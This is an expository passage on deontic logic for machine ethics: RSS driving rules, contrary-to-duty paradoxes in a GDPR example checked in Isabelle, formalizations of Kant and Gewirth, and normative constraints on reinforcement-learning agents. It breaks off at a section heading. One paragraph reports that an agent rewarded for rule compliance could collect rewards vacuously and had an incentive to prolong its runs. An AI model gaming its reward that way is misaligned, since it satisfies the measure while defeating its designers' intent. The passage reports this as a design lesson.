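Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a given duty, as distinct from whether it fulfils that duty. The program calculates the best and worst total value that can follow each action and discards any action whose best result is below another action's worst. An ordinary model checker then tests whether every remaining action guarantees the property the duty requires.

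The test case was a published controller that merges onto a highway, cruises and exits. It passed three basic checks: the car can get onto the highway, can reach the exit within four steps, and has at least one possible future without a collision. But the car has a duty to avoid collisions only in the state where it has abandoned the merge, because in the other states another car can always hit it.

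The program even rejected a conditional duty that sounds like a tautology: given that there is never a collision, the car ought to see to it that there is never a collision. In this logic, the condition affects only which histories count when the program ranks the actions. The car must still guarantee the result in every history its action leaves open, including those where another driver hits it.

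If uncertainty about other drivers means that a collision can follow any action, and a collision has the lowest value, then every action has the same worst case and the program can't discard any of them. The car would then have duties only about things that will happen whatever it does. This would explain why the first model permits the car to leave the highway early from any state where it can reach the exit in time.

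In a second model, the other car usually avoids collisions, and the controller can choose whether to yield. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave this model two sets of weights. The results are for the state where the car is passing an entry to the highway:

| Property | First model | Second model, yielding favoured | Second model, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision in the next step | no | yes | no |
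| Permission not to insist on waiting for right of way | yes | no | yes |
| Permission to make sure that it does not wait | no | no | yes |

The second row is their test for assertive driving, which Mobileye wants to allow so that cautious cars don't hold up traffic, and the third is their test for aggressive driving. The first model passes the test for assertive driving only because its car always waits. The car has no alternative, so its waiting isn't deliberate, and it can never use the permission it has. In the second model, the weights that allow assertive driving also allow aggressive driving and remove the duty to avoid a collision. None of the three versions separates assertive from aggressive driving the way Mobileye wants.

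In 2020, the two authors translated this rule as a duty not to insist on waiting, but in 2021 they translated it as a permission. The later version is closer to the RSS paper, which criticises overcautious driving but never says that a car must push in.

Favouring polite driving had another side effect. Suppose the car is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. When the weights made courteous cruising the only optimal action, the car spent at least one extra step on the highway and could lose its permission to exit early, even though no rule prohibited early exits.

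### RSS in later proofs and standards

Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page repeats the five rules without discussing this criticism. Its example for the fifth rule is an obstacle that suddenly appears in the car's own path, which fits the narrow definition.

Later formal work has concentrated on collisions. In 2022, Hasuo noted that the existing proofs for RSS were done by hand and that its five principles were informal. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a logic for proving that a manoeuvre stays safe throughout and achieves its goal, such as pulling over at a chosen spot. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to junctions, with an algorithm that finds a safe starting condition automatically. These proofs concern what happens when a car follows a given strategy. They have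 no operators for duty or permission, so the puzzles about refraining don't arise, but they also can't express the complaint about the red car.

Researchers still use RSS as a yardstick. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic situations for testing, calls RSS widely adopted but replaces its deliberately cautious distances with ones closer to the physical limit. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that hand over some driving functions to an external service.

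RSS also influenced standards. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance in China approved standard 0116-2019, which is based on it. A working group of the engineering association IEEE took a more neutral approach and reviewed RSS alongside several rival models, according to IEEE (2021). In 2022 it published IEEE 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users. According to IEEE (2026), it published a guide to applying the standard in April 2025 and an amendment covering more scenarios and road users in May 2026. When the amendment was published, the group's eight voting members included Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye.

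IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page states that the working group's standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The standard covers what a car should expect other drivers to do, such as how hard they might brake. It does not settle whether the car shares the blame when its own braking leads two other drivers to collide.

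## A data protection rule that makes everything obligatory

The rules of RSS tell a car how to avoid causing an accident. Many moral and legal rules tell people what to do after somebody has done wrong. Someone who returns a library book late must pay a fine, and someone who hurts a friend should apologise. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, because they take effect only when somebody breaches another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that most people neglect their duties from time to time, and that what they do next still matters.

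Standard deontic logic handles such obligations badly. In one published example, four reasonable statements about data protection imply that it is obligatory to kill a woman called Mary. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, used the example to demonstrate LogiKEy, their method for testing rules and logics together on a computer. The statements are roughly as follows:

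1. A company must process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase that data without delay.
3. It must keep the data if it processes it lawfully.
4. It has processed some data unlawfully.

Statements 1 and 2 come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Statement 3 comes from elsewhere, such as the company's agreement with a customer, and statement 4 is a fact. The formula for statement 3 expresses the duty to keep the data as a duty not to erase it.

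### From four statements to any obligation

The data in the example belongs to Peter, a European, so the GDPR protects it. If we leave that background out and write O(p) for "p is obligatory", the statements become the first four lines of a proof:

1. O(lawful)
2. ¬lawful → O(erase)
3. O(lawful → ¬erase)
4. ¬lawful
5. O(¬erase), from lines 1 and 3
6. O(erase), from lines 2 and 4
7. ¬(O(erase) ∧ O(¬erase)), an axiom of the logic

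Line 5 uses axiom K, under which O(p → q) and O(p) together imply O(q). Line 7 is an instance of axiom D, under which nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Lines 5 and 6 contradict line 7, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.

Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction but not the absurd duties. "If the company erases the data, then if it does not erase it, it kills Mary" is a logical truth, because nobody can both erase and not erase the same data. Standard deontic logic makes every logical truth obligatory, so the proof can continue without line 7:

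8. O(erase → (¬erase → kill))
9. O(¬erase → kill), from lines 6 and 8 by K
10. O(kill), from lines 5 and 9 by K

The same steps work if killing is replaced with any other act. In terms of possible worlds, an ideal world would be one where the company both erases the data and keeps it. No such world exists, so any claim about all ideal worlds is vacuously true.

Benzmüller and colleagues gave the statements to the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Its countermodel finder, Nitpick, found no situation in which all of them hold, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Other queries produced proofs that the company must erase Peter's data, must not erase it, and must kill Mary. Mary is in the file only as a second named person, and no rule mentions her. The proof that the company must kill her does not use axiom D.

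### Chisholm's puzzle

The pattern comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his four sentences: Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them; and he doesn't go. The derivation is the same with "Jones goes" in place of "lawful" and "he tells them" in place of "¬erase", and it ends with Jones obliged both to tell them and not to tell them.

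An obvious suspicion is that the translation is at fault. In the data protection file, O covers the whole conditional for the duty to keep but only its second half for the duty to erase. There are four possible combinations:

| Duty to keep lawful data | Duty to erase unlawful data | Result for Peter's data |
|---|---|---|
| O(lawful → ¬erase) | ¬lawful → O(erase) | contradiction |
| O(lawful → ¬erase) | O(¬lawful → erase) | the company must keep it |
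| lawful → O(¬erase) | O(¬lawful → erase) | no duty either way |
| lawful → O(¬erase) | ¬lawful → O(erase) | the company must erase it |

When O covers the whole duty to erase, the rule adds nothing, because O(lawful) already implies it. In the same way, a man's duty not to steal implied that it ought to be that if he steals, he gets a medal.

The last combination gives the intended answer, and a programmer might well choose it without thinking of the others. It has two drawbacks. First, O(lawful) and O(erase) imply O(lawful ∧ erase), so the company ought to process the data lawfully and also erase it, although its agreement requires it to keep lawfully processed data. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. Second, because the company did not process Peter's data lawfully, the duty to keep it is vacuously true, and so is "if the company processed this data lawfully, it must kill Mary".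 *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) rejects conditional duties of this form for that reason. A designer could use such rules to find out what the company must do now, but not what it would have had to do if it had obeyed the law.

Attaching times to the duties would also help with Peter's data, because the duty to process it lawfully applies before the breach and the duty to erase it applies afterwards. But Jones would presumably phone his neighbours before setting out, so his duty about whether to tell them doesn't come after the breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version with no sequence of events: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs.

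### Conditional obligation as a single operator

Dyadic deontic logic treats "q is obligatory, given p" as one operator with two places, O(q | p), instead of combining an ordinary conditional with an ordinary O. The logic ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional duty O(q) is a duty given something that is always true, so it holds if q is true in all the best worlds overall. LogiKEy's example uses system E, a version by the logician Lennart Åqvist.

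The rules for Peter's data become O(lawful | protected), O(erase | protected ∧ ¬lawful) and O(¬erase | protected ∧ lawful). Suppose that in the best world the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it, in the second best it processes the data unlawfully and erases it, and in the worst it processes the data unlawfully and keeps it. All three rules are then true, even if the actual world is the worst one. Nitpick found a model of the rules and the breach together, which shows that they are consistent, and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. The provers timed out without finding a contradiction.

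The drawback is that a conditional duty and the fact that triggers it no longer imply an unconditional duty. That inference, called factual detachment, produced line 6 of the proof. Without it, the rules imply O(¬erase) rather than O(erase), because in the best worlds the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it. A program that checked only for unconditional duties would therefore keep data that the law requires it to erase. To get the right answer, it has to check what is obligatory given the unlawful processing. The published test in system E doesn't show this problem, because it repeats the checks for consistency and for an obligation to kill Mary but omits the earlier ones about erasing or keeping the data.

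Unrestricted factual detachment can produce dubious duties. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Detachment then gives him a duty to kill her gently merely because he is going to kill her, even though he could still leave her alone. A common compromise allows detachment only when the triggering fact is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. That seems to suit Peter's data, since the company can't undo what it did.

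In system E, however, "settled" means true in every world of the model. In the Isabelle file, only a subscript distinguishes this from being true in the actual world. If a designer enters the unlawful processing as settled, the model has no worlds where the company obeyed the law. The first rule still requires all the best worlds to be lawful, so no world can be best, and every duty is vacuously true again, including the duty to kill Mary. A consistency check would not catch this, because system E allows rankings without a best world.

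José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a dyadic logic in 2002 that avoids this trap. Their logic applies a conditional duty only where people can still fulfil it, and it separates actual from ideal obligations. Once the company can no longer avoid the unlawful processing but can still either erase or keep the data, it has an actual obligation to erase the data. Its ideal obligation is to process the data lawfully and keep it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, however, "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. For a program that has to act after a breach, the actual obligation seems the natural choice. Loewer and Belzer found in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that each kind of conditional operator in the earlier proposals has its virtues but captures only part of what "ought" means.

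### Changing the logic under the rules

LogiKEy makes such comparisons practical because it does not require a new prover for each deontic logic. Isabelle works in higher-order logic, which can express statements about functions and sets as well as individual things. LogiKEy represents each deontic formula as a function that returns true or false for each possible world, and the designer defines O in terms of those worlds. In system E, O means that every best p-world is a q-world. The embedding takes about 30 lines. Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

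The work has three layers: the logics, the ethical or legal rules written in them, and the applications that use the rules. The designer may have to change a lower layer to fix a problem in a higher one. The data protection file starts by importing either standard deontic logic or system E, and the designer can run the same provers and countermodel finder with either. Switching from the first to the second still required rewriting the three rules with two-place instead of one-place obligations. Carmo and Jones's logic is also available, and formalizations of Kant's and Gewirth's ethics build on dyadic logics of this kind.

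Comparing the two logics helps to locate a fault. A designer who had only standard deontic logic would see a contradiction and might delete a good rule, such as the duty to erase. The contradiction disappears in system E, although the law, the agreement and the breach stay the same, so it came from the way standard deontic logic represents conditional duties. The smart home's designers, by contrast, could remove the fault in their system by changing the description of the lamp.

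Some logics are harder to test this way. A master's thesis embedded a temporal version of the logic of agency used for the driving rules, and the countermodel search stopped responding. That logic requires infinite models, but Isabelle's model finders search only for finite ones.

### Recent systems for conflicting rules

Engesser and Ciabattoni use a more limited logic, which allows a duty to do or not do one basic thing, but not a duty to do "A or B" or "if A then B". The designer supplies conditional duties as separate statements, and each duty takes effect when its condition is true. In Peter's case, there is a duty to have processed his data lawfully and a duty to erase it. The duty to keep the data never takes effect, and nothing follows about Mary. A real conflict between two duties doesn't produce a contradiction either. Each rule has a weight, and the program chooses the decision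 with the lowest total weight of violations, so the designer still has to decide how bad each violation is.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that a fixed set of rules can rarely capture the full moral complexity of a situation in advance. In their design, one module uses deontic logic to work out which types of action an AI agent may take, and the agent chooses among them. When the agent makes a mistake, an adviser reports what it should have done and why, and the module revises its reasons. Their example is a therapy assistant that must protect confidentiality but also respond to a risk of self-harm.

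Other researchers apply explicit rules to agents that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. One method adds a normative supervisor, a program that uses a theorem prover to work out which actions comply with the rules and then restricts the agent's choices. A newer method, the normative restraining bolt, penalizes the agent whenever it breaks a rule. An earlier type of bolt rewarded compliance instead, which had an unforeseen effect. An agent complies with a conditional rule whenever the rule's condition is false, so it could earn rewards without doing anything relevant, and it had an incentive to make its run last longer.

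Penalties for breaking rules can also have surprising effects. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) trained a simulated merchant to gather wood and ore and sell them at a market. When the only rule was to avoid dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. When they added a higher-priority rule that it must reach the market before sunset, the merchant crossed one dangerous area and avoided a second, even though the route through the second offered more resources.

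Strict priorities cause a similar problem where risk is unavoidable. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, since any journey carries some risk. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, therefore let a large improvement on a less important rule outweigh a slight loss on a more important one. They tested this in the arcade game Pac-Man, with three rules. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and must stop for a turn after eating one. The first two rules conflict, and the last is a contrary-to-duty obligation. They averaged the results over 20 trained agents, each playing 10,000 games:

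| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Games with no ghost eaten before 100 points | 73% | 3% |
| Ghosts eaten per game | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to stop after eating, per game | 3.39 | 0.003 |
| Games won | 85% | 90% |

The conflict forces the agents to eat at least one ghost, and they almost always stopped after one, which is close to the best possible compromise. The result depends heavily on the training algorithm. With a different one and only the two conflicting rules, the agents failed to eat a ghost in time in 41% of games and won just 18%. When the rule about stopping was added, they failed in only 12% of games and won 77%, although that rule seems to have nothing to do with eating a ghost in time. The team had searched for new penalties for each set of rules, so the extra rule may not have caused the improvement.

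## Kant and Gewirth in a proof assistant

Researchers can also use LogiKEy's method, together with the dyadic logic of Carmo and Jones, to formalize whole ethical theories in a proof assistant. Immanuel Kant derived all duties from one principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several versions. The Kantian reasoner in the 2021 smart home uses the version that forbids treating people merely as means. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) formalized a different version, the Formula of Universal Law, under which people should act only on principles they could at the same time will as a law for everyone.

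Singh added this law as an axiom to an existing Isabelle implementation of Carmo and Jones's logic, in about 100 lines of code, and reported that the system prohibits lies, permits jokes and permits lying to a murderer. The paper won KI 2022's *Best Paper Award*. However, one of its definitions, as printed, makes the law prohibit everything it applies to, even if that is something harmless like carrying an umbrella.

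### From the false promise to a formula

In Kant's best-known example, someone who needs money borrows it by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, lenders would stop lending. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. On one reading, the practice of promising would disappear, so the false promise would become impossible. But that reading can't explain why it is wrong for a mother to kill her crying children to get some sleep, because killing doesn't depend on any practice. Singh therefore follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a principle is wrong if everyone acting on it would defeat its purpose. If all mothers killed loud children, this mother could not be secure in her life, since her mother might have killed her as an infant.

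The formalization builds up to the law in steps:

- A maxim is a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
- A person s wills the maxim if C → A(s) holds in every world.
- The maxim is effective for s if, in every world, G holds exactly when s wills the maxim.
- It is not universalizable if the following conditional is true: if everyone wills it, it is not effective for s.
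- The Formula of Universal Law is the axiom that a maxim is prohibited if it is well-formed and not universalizable.

In the false-promise example, C is being short of cash, A is falsely promising to repay a loan, and G is getting easy money. Suppose everyone makes such promises whenever C holds, so everyone wills the maxim. Lenders then no longer believe anybody, so the borrower gets no money. The borrower wills the maxim, but G is false, so the maxim is not effective. It is therefore not universalizable, and the law prohibits it.

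Two details of these definitions are odd. Willing is a material conditional, so a person who is never short of cash wills the maxim without ever promising anything. The second oddity is that only the act varies from person to person, while the circumstances and the goal are fixed statements, such as that one particular borrower is short of cash. Read literally, the universalized maxim means that everyone makes false promises whenever that borrower is short of cash.

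### Why some maxims had to be excluded

While testing the law, Singh found that it is inconsistent if it covers every possible maxim. It has to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh calls the remaining maxims well-formed.

The inconsistency is easy to reproduce by hand if "prohibited" means that the person ought not to do the act. An example is the maxim "in any circumstances, whistle or don't whistle, in order to make 2 + 2 equal 5". Everyone always either whistles or doesn't, so everyone wills this maxim. Nobody reaches the goal, so the maxim is not effective, and an unrestricted law prohibits it. People then ought neither to whistle nor to refrain from whistling, which is a contradiction. But the underlying logic has an axiom that a contradiction is never obligatory, as the Isabelle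 code in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) shows, so the law is inconsistent with the logic. The problem disappears if the maxim is excluded on the ground that its circumstances guarantee its act.

Singh considers the discovery philosophically interesting. Philosophers had not discussed well-formedness, and a principle of the form "do X when X, for the sake of X" cannot guide anyone. The countermodel finder Nitpick then found a model with one world and two people in which the restricted law holds, so the law is consistent with the base logic.

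### The eight tests

Singh wrote eight tests, based on moral intuition and the philosophical literature, to measure how faithful the formalization is to Kant, and used Isabelle to prove or refute each one. For comparison, Singh also tested the base logic without any Kantian axiom and implemented and tested Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization, which centres on the idea that what is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone.

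| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is not already a theorem of the base logic | fails | passes | passes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for all | fails | passes | passes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | fails | fails | passes |
| "A and B" is obligatory exactly when A is and B is | fails | fails | passes |
| Acts that not everyone could do are prohibited | fails | fails | passes |
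| The law judges maxims, not bare acts | fails | fails | passes |
| It can prohibit acts that rely on a convention, such as promising | fails | fails | passes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as violence | fails | fails | passes |

Any system that passes the test on "A and B" also passes the one about contradictory obligations. If A and not-A were both obligatory, the contradiction "A and not-A" would be obligatory too, which the logic rules out.

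Singh ran the tests repeatedly while writing the formalization and aimed for a perfect score, so that score is not independent evidence of the formalization's quality. Three of the tests check that the law prohibits something and none checks that it permits anything, so a law that prohibited every maxim would pass all three.

### Lies, jokes and a murderer at the door

Singh's main demonstrations include acts that the law ought to permit. Critics of Kant have objected that a ban on lying would also cover jokes. Korsgaard replied that a lie works only if somebody believes it, whereas a joke is meant to amuse and doesn't need to be believed.

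For the lie, Singh assumes a well-formed maxim of knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. Singh also assumes a convention of trust, that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. The intended argument is that universal lying would therefore defeat the liar's goal. Isabelle proves that the maxim is prohibited. The joke's goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood, and Isabelle proves that its maxim is permissible.

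The harder case is a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. If everyone lied to murderers, it seems that murderers would stop believing the answers, so the lie would fail and the law would prohibit it. Korsgaard's answer, which *Kantian Maxims and Lying* also sets out, is that murderers rarely reveal what they are. This one thinks you don't know his plan, so even if everyone lies to murderers, he has no reason to expect a lie, and it still works. Korsgaard accepts that this does not help with a murderer who announces his plan, and says that one should refuse to answer him.

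Singh's version assumes the following:

- If the murderer believes you, he thinks the victim is out.
- People don't believe a statement if they think the speaker is lying.
- If everyone acts on a maxim, people expect others to act on it whenever they think those others believe themselves to be in its circumstances.

Singh considers the last of these the strongest assumption. The other, more technical assumptions are that the murderer's maxim and yours are both well-formed, and that the murderer is at the door in every world under consideration. Isabelle then proves that lying to him is permissible.

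### A negation in the wrong place

The paper explains well-formedness as the circumstances not containing the act or the goal. The printed formula is:

well-formed(C, A, G) for s ≡ ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)))

The symbol ∀w means "in every world". Because the arrow is a material conditional, ¬(C → A(s)) means that C holds and s does not do A. For the false promise, there are five kinds of world to consider:

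| Short of cash | Makes the false promise | Gets easy money | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | either | either | no |

The formula holds only if the last column has a "yes" for every world. A maxim is therefore well-formed for a person only if its circumstances always hold, the person never does the act, and nobody ever reaches the goal.

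A maxim is well-formed for a person only if that person never performs the act in any world. Such a person does not will the maxim, because willing it means doing the act whenever the circumstances hold. So it is false that everyone wills it. The definition of "not universalizable" begins with "if everyone wills it", so every well-formed maxim is vacuously not universalizable, and the law prohibits it, even "when it rains, carry an umbrella to stay dry". But if a borrower makes a false promise in even one world, the maxim is not well-formed for that borrower and the law doesn't prohibit it.

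The paper's proofs fit this calculation. Isabelle can list the facts that a proof uses, and Singh cites this as a reason to trust the system's verdicts. In the proof about lying, the step showing that the maxim is not universalizable uses only the assumptions that the maxim is a triple and is well-formed, plus some standard facts about pairs. No step uses the definition of a lie or the convention of trust, so the same proof would rule out any other well-formed maxim. Nitpick's output in the appendix also fits. To show that the law is not a theorem of the base logic, Nitpick produced a well-formed maxim in a model with one person and one world, where the circumstances are true and the act and goal are false.

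The printed definitions do not explain everything Singh reported. They add prohibitions only on acts that a person never performs, and it is hard to see how these could stop other obligations from contradicting each other, as two of the tests require. The tested code may therefore contain something the printed definitions omit.

The result for jokes has a different problem. The proof that joking is permissible assumes a well-formed maxim, and the law prohibits every well-formed maxim. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", no maxim can satisfy all the assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true and Isabelle could equally prove that joking is prohibited. The paper describes a joke in words, but the contradiction would follow from a natural formalization, in which "the goal requires that somebody believes it" is a material conditional from the goal to the belief. In a well-formed maxim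 nobody ever reaches the goal, so this conditional is always true, and no well-formed maxim can have a goal that does not require belief.

The proof about the murderer has the same problem, since it assumes that your maxim is well-formed. Of its six assumptions, it uses only that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door. According to a comment in the proof, the common-sense assumptions are unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. The proof therefore does not use Korsgaard's argument about what the murderer believes.

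Nitpick's consistency check of the law could not have revealed any of this, because a law that prohibits every well-formed maxim is still consistent. Asking Nitpick for a model that also contains a well-formed, permissible joke would have revealed it.

Moving the negation would make the definition match the paper's description. A maxim would be well-formed if there is *some* world where the circumstances hold without the act, and some world where they hold without the goal. This still excludes the breakfast and whistling maxims. Willing would also have to be judged separately in each world, as the Isabelle proofs seem to do, because under the printed definition a person who fails to do the act even once doesn't will the maxim at all. With both changes, a maxim is not universalizable if its goal fails in every world where everyone wills it. The proof about lying would then rely on the convention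 of trust.

Even the repaired law can be vacuous. Suppose two people want to play chess, and each considers the maxim of playing white in order to have a game. There is no world in which both play white, so the maxim is vacuously not universalizable. The same is true of playing black, so the law prohibits both maxims. Kant's critics have long raised cases like this. The designer would have to decide which worlds to include before the test could give a sensible answer.

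### Tailored maxims and a logic without circumstances

Singh acknowledges another difficulty, which philosophers call tailoring. In one case, a man called John Doe plans to lie for money and limits his maxim to people who share his name. The maxim then passes the test, because a few lies by people called John Doe would not destroy anybody's trust. One could require the circumstances to be morally relevant, but then somebody has to define relevance. Another of Singh's examples shows why that definition matters. "When I am a man, I will marry a man" seems to fail, because universal obedience would end reproduction. Kantians reply that the real maxim is "When I love a man, I will marry him", which passes. A program that received the maxim in the wrong form would classify the marriage as wrong.

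*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* leaves circumstances out of maxims to avoid tailoring. In its logic, FULL, a maxim consists of an action and a purpose. To universalize a maxim, the program replaces the names of individuals with variables. Karli's plan to make a false promise to Jan to get travel money becomes "everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody". Unlike in Singh's version, each person acts for their own purpose. The program then adds the assumption that Karli wills both this universal law and her own maxim. If this leads to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible.

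A designer can still tailor a maxim after its circumstances are removed, by putting the same details into its purpose. FULL prohibits Karli's plan to murder a rival for a job because someone else with the same purpose would murder Karli. But she could describe her purpose as securing the job for a person with a particular set of fingerprints, which are her own. The program replaces names but keeps descriptions, so unless its background facts include another person with this purpose, nobody murders Karli in the universalized world and the program finds no contradiction.

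The proof about the false promise uses the background facts that somebody else wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. Under the universal law, somebody makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises and Karli's promise can't get her any money. But acting on her maxim commits her to thinking it can.

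This proof does not need the universal law. By the third fact, a single false promise anywhere destroys all belief in promises, and Karli's own is enough. Her maxim contradicts itself even if no one else acts on it, so the proof doesn't capture Kant's complaint that she makes an exception of herself. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* concedes that real promising survives occasional breaches and leaves quantifiers such as "most" to future work. The murder proof does not have this fault, because Karli's job is in danger only if there is a second murderer.

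The same gap makes some harmless plans impermissible. In FULL, a person who wills one thing also wills whatever it implies. A material conditional is true whenever its second part is true, so someone who wills anything wills every background fact. Suppose Karli knocks on wood for luck, and the background facts include that this doesn't bring luck. Acting on her maxim commits her to thinking that it does, which contradicts the fact she also wills, so the program classes knocking on wood as impermissible. A designer could have the program test each maxim alone first and class such plans as futile rather than wrong, but the false promise would then also count as futile until somebody weakened the fact about belief.

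FULL handles a case that is difficult for many versions of the test. Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has more leisure. The background facts are that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help from others. If everyone followed Karli's maxim, nobody would help her and she would not be alive. But willing anything requires being alive, so she wills a contradiction. Kantians distinguish this from the false promise, where the plan itself stops working, and derive a looser duty from Karli's case, which is that she must help somebody sometimes.

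FULL defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. Since it is impermissible for Karli to help nobody for the sake of leisure, it is obligatory for her to help somebody *for the sake of leisure*. By the same definition, she ought to refrain, for the purpose of getting travel money, from making the false promise. The logic is supposed to improve on rules about actions alone by judging people's reasons as well, but here it attaches the bad plan's reason to the good deed.

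Kant's principle can be formalized in many ways. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, describes another Isabelle version as a personal interpretation, intended mainly to teach modeling in Isabelle.

### Gewirth's missing premises

Kant's principle needs a formal definition of what it is to will a law for everyone. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth instead left a long argument in ordinary language, which a proof assistant can check for missing steps. His Principle of Generic Consistency is that every agent must accept, on pain of contradicting itself, that it and all other agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle. Its main steps are as follows:

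1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, in my view.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which other people must respect.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Because the argument starts from "I", Fuenmayor and Benzmüller extended Carmo and Jones's logic with the philosopher David Kaplan's theory of words like "I". In this theory, a sentence is valid if it is true whoever utters it, in the world where they utter it. "I exist" is therefore valid, although nobody exists necessarily. They used Nitpick to check that the extended logic doesn't collapse as Mally's did, and Nitpick found a situation where something is true without being obligatory.

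With this notion of validity, Isabelle confirmed Gewirth's claim that moving from "I" to "every agent" is a matter of logic alone. The gap was between steps 4 and 5. Using automated provers along the way, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that the argument needed two premises that Gewirth had not stated, and a change to a third:

- **Goodness.** If something is possible, it is obligatory on the condition that it is necessarily good from an agent's point of view.
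- **Interference.** Somebody successfully interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is no longer possible.
- **Ought implies can.** Kant's principle that whatever is obligatory is possible already follows from the logic, but the argument needs a stronger one. If something ought to be the case, then it *ought to be possible*.

The last change is closer to what Gewirth wrote, since he held that if I ought to do something, nobody ought to interfere with my capacity to do it.

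A few steps now close the gap. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so by the premise about goodness they ought to be the case, and therefore they ought to be possible. By the premise about interference, this is equivalent to saying that nobody ought to interfere with them, which is how the encoding defines a right. The proof also needs the premise that people can lack freedom and well-being, because in this logic nothing is obligatory unless it could fail to happen. A standard laptop verifies the whole proof in under a second.

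The proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Nitpick showed that the premises are consistent by finding a model with one individual and two worlds. Neither result shows that the premises are true. The moral conclusion depends mostly on the added premise about goodness, which goes straight from what an agent necessarily finds good to what ought to be the case. A critic of Gewirth who grants that I need my freedom but denies that anyone else has to care would reject that premise. The formalization at least makes it possible to identify the premise in dispute.

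The premise about interference has consequences that were probably unintended. Under it, something is impossible if and only if some person interferes with it, so if an earthquake makes somebody's well-being impossible, it follows that some person has interfered with that well-being. The formula covers every state of affairs, so it also implies that somebody is interfering with 2 + 2 being 5. It is plausible that successful interference makes a thing impossible, but not the converse. Keeping only the plausible half might break the proof, though, because Carmo and Jones's logic lets a reasoner replace an obligatory statement with an equivalent one but not, in general, with a weaker one.

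Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe a right as a duty on every *other* individual not to interfere, but their formula places that duty on every individual, including the right's holder. My right to well-being therefore includes a duty on me not to destroy my own well-being. Gewirth's phrase about respecting the generic rights of others "as well as of myself" may fit that reading, but under it, people who voluntarily gave up their freedom would be violating their own rights.

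These details would matter if a machine applied the principle, because a machine that reasoned with Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's premise about interference would look for someone to hold responsible after every earthquake. They mention András Kornai's proposal to bind a future artificial general intelligence to Gewirth's principle, so that it could not violate human rights without contradicting itself, and they present their encoding as a step towards assessing that idea.

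## Which kinds of check find which gaps, and what they miss

Nitpick found a situation in which all of Gewirth's premises hold, so they are consistent. They still imply that some person has interfered whenever an earthquake ruins somebody's well-being. A consistency test can't reveal this, because consistent premises can have absurd consequences. Somebody has to derive the consequence and judge it. Several of the faulty rules and formulas described so far would pass one kind of check and fail another.

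### Five checks

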